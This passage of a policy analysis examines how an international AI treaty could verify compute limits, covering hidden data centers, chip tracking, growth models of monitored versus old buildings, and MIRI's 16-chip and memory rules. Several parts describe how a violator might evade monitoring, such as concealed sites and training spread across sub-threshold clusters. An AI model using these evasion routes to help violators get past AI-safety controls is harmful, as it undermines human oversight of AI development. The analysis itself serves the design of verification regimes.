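A host that means to cheat may not declare its data center. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA's older system concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Better-designed declared plants would not have helped the inspectors there. Baker finds no known major failure under the newer agreements, which give inspectors wider access, but inspectors still rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies about where to look.

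Opinions differ on how easy it would be to find a hidden data center. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues fairly confidently that one could be found. It notes that even public satellite images show the power lines serving aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much electricity as a data center, and that an inspector could then visit any site using a suspicious amount. This works for very large sites in countries that let the inspector in.

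Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful that smaller hidden data centers can be detected. They base their 10 MW threshold for reliable detection on an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They conclude that as a violation requires less computing, searches for hidden sites will fail before monitoring of declared sites does.

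Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips. They think that searching for secret data centers might work above about 50,000 chips, but that a smaller number will probably be too easy to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could leave only about a million untraced. A million chips is a very loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, since it would fill more than ten sites the size of the example.

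Retrofit designs also leave secret data centers unaddressed. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a retrofit scheme, objected that the scheme would fail if a government and its companies could build data centers without the verifier knowing. The reply was that this problem was very important but out of scope, and that the solutions would probably be more political than technical.

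Making cheating riskier in the monitored halls of declared data centers could give a host that still wants to cheat more reason to do it somewhere else. But with portals guarding the declared chips, the host would need a separate supply of chips, as well as power, cooling and staff at a second site. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data center. Satellites might miss it, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees could reveal it.

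How much the shift matters depends on where the treaty sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals to prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could pass the lowest of these limits in under three days but would need almost eight years to pass the highest. A violator could therefore ignore the declared buildings if the limit were low, but a high limit would require a very large site, which is hard to hide, and the violator might have to risk using a declared building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that limits will have to come down over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computing.

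## How much computing new buildings would cover, and when

Even if every country declared all its data centers, a treaty would start with many buildings that weren't designed for monitoring. One argument for focusing on new construction is that these older sites will soon matter little, because AI computing is growing so fast that most of it will be in buildings that don't exist yet. How true this is depends on when the treaty starts and what it prohibits.

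### How fast computing is growing

Researchers add up different kinds of chip in *H100-equivalents*, where a chip with twice the peak speed of an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the world total roughly tripled that year. Growth has probably slowed a little since then. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* is that total capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year. At 2.5-fold growth, the total would be about 50 million by the end of 2026.

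Epoch AI also finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If these additions keep growing at a steady rate, total computing power will eventually grow at the same rate. Some evidence suggests a further slowdown, though it is not statistically significant. The calculations below use growth rates of twofold and 2.5-fold a year.

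According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. That would be the wrong rate to use for total capacity, because a company can break the record by putting chips in one place that would otherwise have gone to several, which adds nothing to the total.

Electricity use grows more slowly than computing. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leading chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, so 2.5-fold growth in computing in a year needs only about 1.8-fold growth in power. An old building can therefore gain computing on a fixed power supply when faster chips are installed every few years.

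### A simple model

Suppose the world's installed computing multiplies by *g* each year, and from today every new chip goes into a building prepared for monitoring. After *n* years the total is *g*ⁿ times what it is now. The unprepared buildings still hold today's amount, which is a share of 1/*g*ⁿ, so the prepared buildings hold:

1 − 1/*g*ⁿ

If *g* is 2, prepared buildings hold 87.5 percent of computing after three years and 99 percent after about 6.6 years. If *g* is 2.5, they hold about 94 percent after three years and 99 percent after about five years.

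The first prepared building takes time to open. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes about 24 months on average from approval to running chips in the United States, 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, and two to three years in most of the countries they studied. During that time, new chips go into buildings that companies have already designed. With a delay of *d* years, the prepared share is zero until the first building opens and 1 − 1/*g*ⁿ⁻ᵈ after that.

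| Years after the decision | *g* = 2, no delay | *g* = 2, two-year delay | *g* = 2.5, no delay | *g* = 2.5, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0% | 84% | 0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 50% | 94% | 60% |
| 5 | 97% | 87.5% | 99% | 94% |
| 7 | 99% | 97% | 99.8% | 99% |

If a treaty took effect within two years of the decision, no prepared buildings would be open yet. If computing grew 2.5-fold a year, the amount in unprepared buildings would rise from 50 million H100-equivalents to more than 300 million before the first prepared building opened. Companies could shorten the delay by adding provisions to buildings already under construction, if the walls and trenches were still open.

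The table also assumes that every builder would take part, which is unrealistic. If a fraction *p* of new computing goes into prepared buildings, the prepared share is *p* times the figure in the table, and it cannot rise above *p*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the United States hosted around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025. If American companies kept that share of new computing and prepared every new building, while nobody else did, worldwide coverage would approach 75 percent. Coverage would stay at zero in China, the country American inspectors would most want to check.

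Some chips are not yet in a working data center. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were running, depending on whether installation took one quarter or two. The lag may be shrinking, since the cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that it had cut its installation time from about three months to weeks. But if computing grows 2.5-fold a year, a three-month lag would leave about 20 percent of all chips in warehouses, trucks or half-finished halls. The verifier would therefore also have to track chips from the factory to the data center, however well companies designed their buildings.

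### Old chips and refilled buildings

The model also assumes that old chips run forever and that nobody puts new chips into old buildings. Both assumptions are wrong, and the first makes the model underestimate the share of computing in new buildings, while the second makes it overestimate that share.

Companies stop training advanced models on old chips before the chips wear out. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Companies keep using them for other work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for several years.

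Suppose every chip retires after exactly four years and nothing replaces it. At 2.5-fold annual growth, about 60 percent of the chips in use at any time are less than a year old. Three years after the first prepared building opened, the only chips left in the old buildings would be those that were less than a year old when it opened. The old buildings would then hold about 4 percent of the world's computing, instead of the 6 percent in the simple model, and would be empty a year later.

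Owners are unlikely to leave old data centers empty, because these already have the grid connections that new ones may wait years for. There are no known figures on how often new chips go into old buildings, but the buildings' power supply limits how much computing they can hold. If owners kept them full of chips as efficient as those elsewhere, their share of computing would equal their share of power. With total power growing 1.8-fold a year, they would still hold about 17 percent of computing after three years. Their share would fall to 1 percent after about eight years, or ten including the construction delay. Some old halls could not cool the newest racks, so the true figure is probably between this estimate and the simple model's.

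### What a treaty would require

In the simple model, the amount of uncovered computing never shrinks, but it becomes a smaller share of a growing total. If *g* is 2.5 and there is no delay, coverage reaches 99 percent after five years. The uncovered 1 percent is then as much computing as the whole world has today, which is more than enough to train all of today's leading models again.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's running AI computing for all its work, including research, training and serving customers. xAI had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4 to 6 percent. Covering 87.5 percent of the world's AI computing would therefore leave enough unmonitored for a company with OpenAI's share, and covering 94 percent would leave enough for one with xAI's.

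Plan A aims to have at least 98.5 percent of existing chips in monitored sites. Including the two-year delay, new buildings alone would take about six and a half years to reach that share if computing grows 2.5-fold a year, and about eight years if it doubles each year. The other 1.5 percent in Plan A is chips that inspectors could not find, so any computing in known but unmonitored buildings would add to it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project calculated that a country secretly using 1.5 percent of computing would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. With several times as much computing, it might need considerably less time.

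A worldwide percentage could also hide a larger gap in one country. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. The sales records that Plan A relies on might not show where those chips ended up.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes a stricter approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its draft sets no percentage and allows no unmonitored cluster above 16 chips. It also bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². At the computing rate assumed earlier, 16 H100s would reach the lower limit in 18 days and the upper one in about five years.

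New construction cannot satisfy a rule like this, because the rule applies to every old cluster, however small its share of the total. If 1 percent of 50 million H100-equivalents remained uncovered, those 500,000 would be enough for more than 31,000 clusters of 16. If they could all work on one training run, they would pass 10²⁴ operations in less than an hour and a half and reach 10²⁷, the highest limit that Koopmanschap and Barten list, in about two months.

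### Why a small gap can grow more dangerous

Better algorithms also make old chips more useful. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, after five years the same chips could train 32 times as many models with that capability as they can today. This would be true even if new buildings had reduced the old sites' share of total computing.

A violator might not need many chips in one place either. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines a loophole in the 16-chip rule. A violator could collect thousands of chips in groups below the threshold, with each group working on a different part of the training data and exchanging results with the others over ordinary internet connections. The draft already prohibited this, but an owner whose group was discovered could deny that it was part of a larger operation.

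MIRI's researcher built a simulator of such networks and recommended a second limit, on memory. Any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would also need monitoring. The memory limit matters most for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Epoch AI counts an A100 as a little under a third of an H100, so the original rule would have allowed about 50 unmonitored A100s in one place. If each had 80 gigabytes of memory, the new limit would allow only 16.

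According to MIRI, the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and require five times as many groups. The network would then need tens of thousands of locations, each visited by technicians, any of whom might report it. These estimates extrapolate from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried, so they are less certain than the chip counts.

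Home computers are a further gap that no data center design can close. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a government would have to enlist 5 to 10 percent of the world's computers and could not do so secretly. Plan A calls for considering limits on consumer chips, or a redesign that makes them useless for training, if production seems likely to roughly double.

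### Closing the gap

States could retrofit old sites, move the chips into prepared buildings, restrict what the sites do, or shut them down. The best choice depends mostly on the site's size.

Retrofitting makes most sense at the largest data centers. Epoch AI tracks 86 data centers that together hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing. If inspectors could equip all 86 with something like the retrofit system that Cankaya describes, they would cover that share. Even at 2.5-fold growth, new buildings could not cover as much until about two years and eight months after a decision to prepare them. The other 56 percent would be harder to retrofit, because it is spread over sites that are smaller or less well known.

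Moving chips to a monitored hall suits small clusters. A university with 64 H100s could send its eight servers there and keep using them over the internet, as cloud customers do. A million H100s would fill 125,000 servers, which 25 loading docks like the example site's could receive in 100 working days if each dock took 50 servers a day.

Moving the largest sites would be wasteful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that a stock of more than 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and buildings. That would take the entire power supply of a hundred sites the size of the example. Chips three years behind the newest use about 2.7 times as much electricity for the same work, so an owner would rather use the space for new ones.

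Old sites could remain useful in the meantime under restrictions, such as slow connections between racks to hinder large training runs. The states could also agree that new AI chips may go only into monitored buildings. An owner who wanted to refill an old hall with new chips would then have to retrofit it for monitoring first, so unmonitored buildings would not keep their share of computing for years.

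As prepared buildings multiply, closing the old sites would remove a smaller share of the world's computing. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year, closing every unprepared site one year after the first prepared building opens would remove 40 percent of the total, and the industry would need a little over four months to add it back. After three years, it would remove only about 6 percent, which the industry would replace in less than a month. Owners would still lose chips with years of use left in them, and a country with few new buildings would lose far more than the average. Growth alone would not make the old sites safe to ignore, but early design could make the losses from closing them small enough to accept.

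Some agreements could tolerate unmonitored old sites. A pilot that covered a list of named data centers could do so easily, since its terms would not apply to other sites. A deal to declare only the very largest training runs could also tolerate them if its limit rose with the world's computing. Suppose the limit were a run that used 10 percent of all computing for three months. If the old sites held 6 percent of all computing, they would all have to work together for five months to reach the limit, and if they held 1 percent, they would need two and a half years.

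Under a limit fixed at 10²⁴ operations, or a complete pause in training, inspectors would need the old sites to be monitored, sealed or switched off from the start, regardless of what companies had built since.
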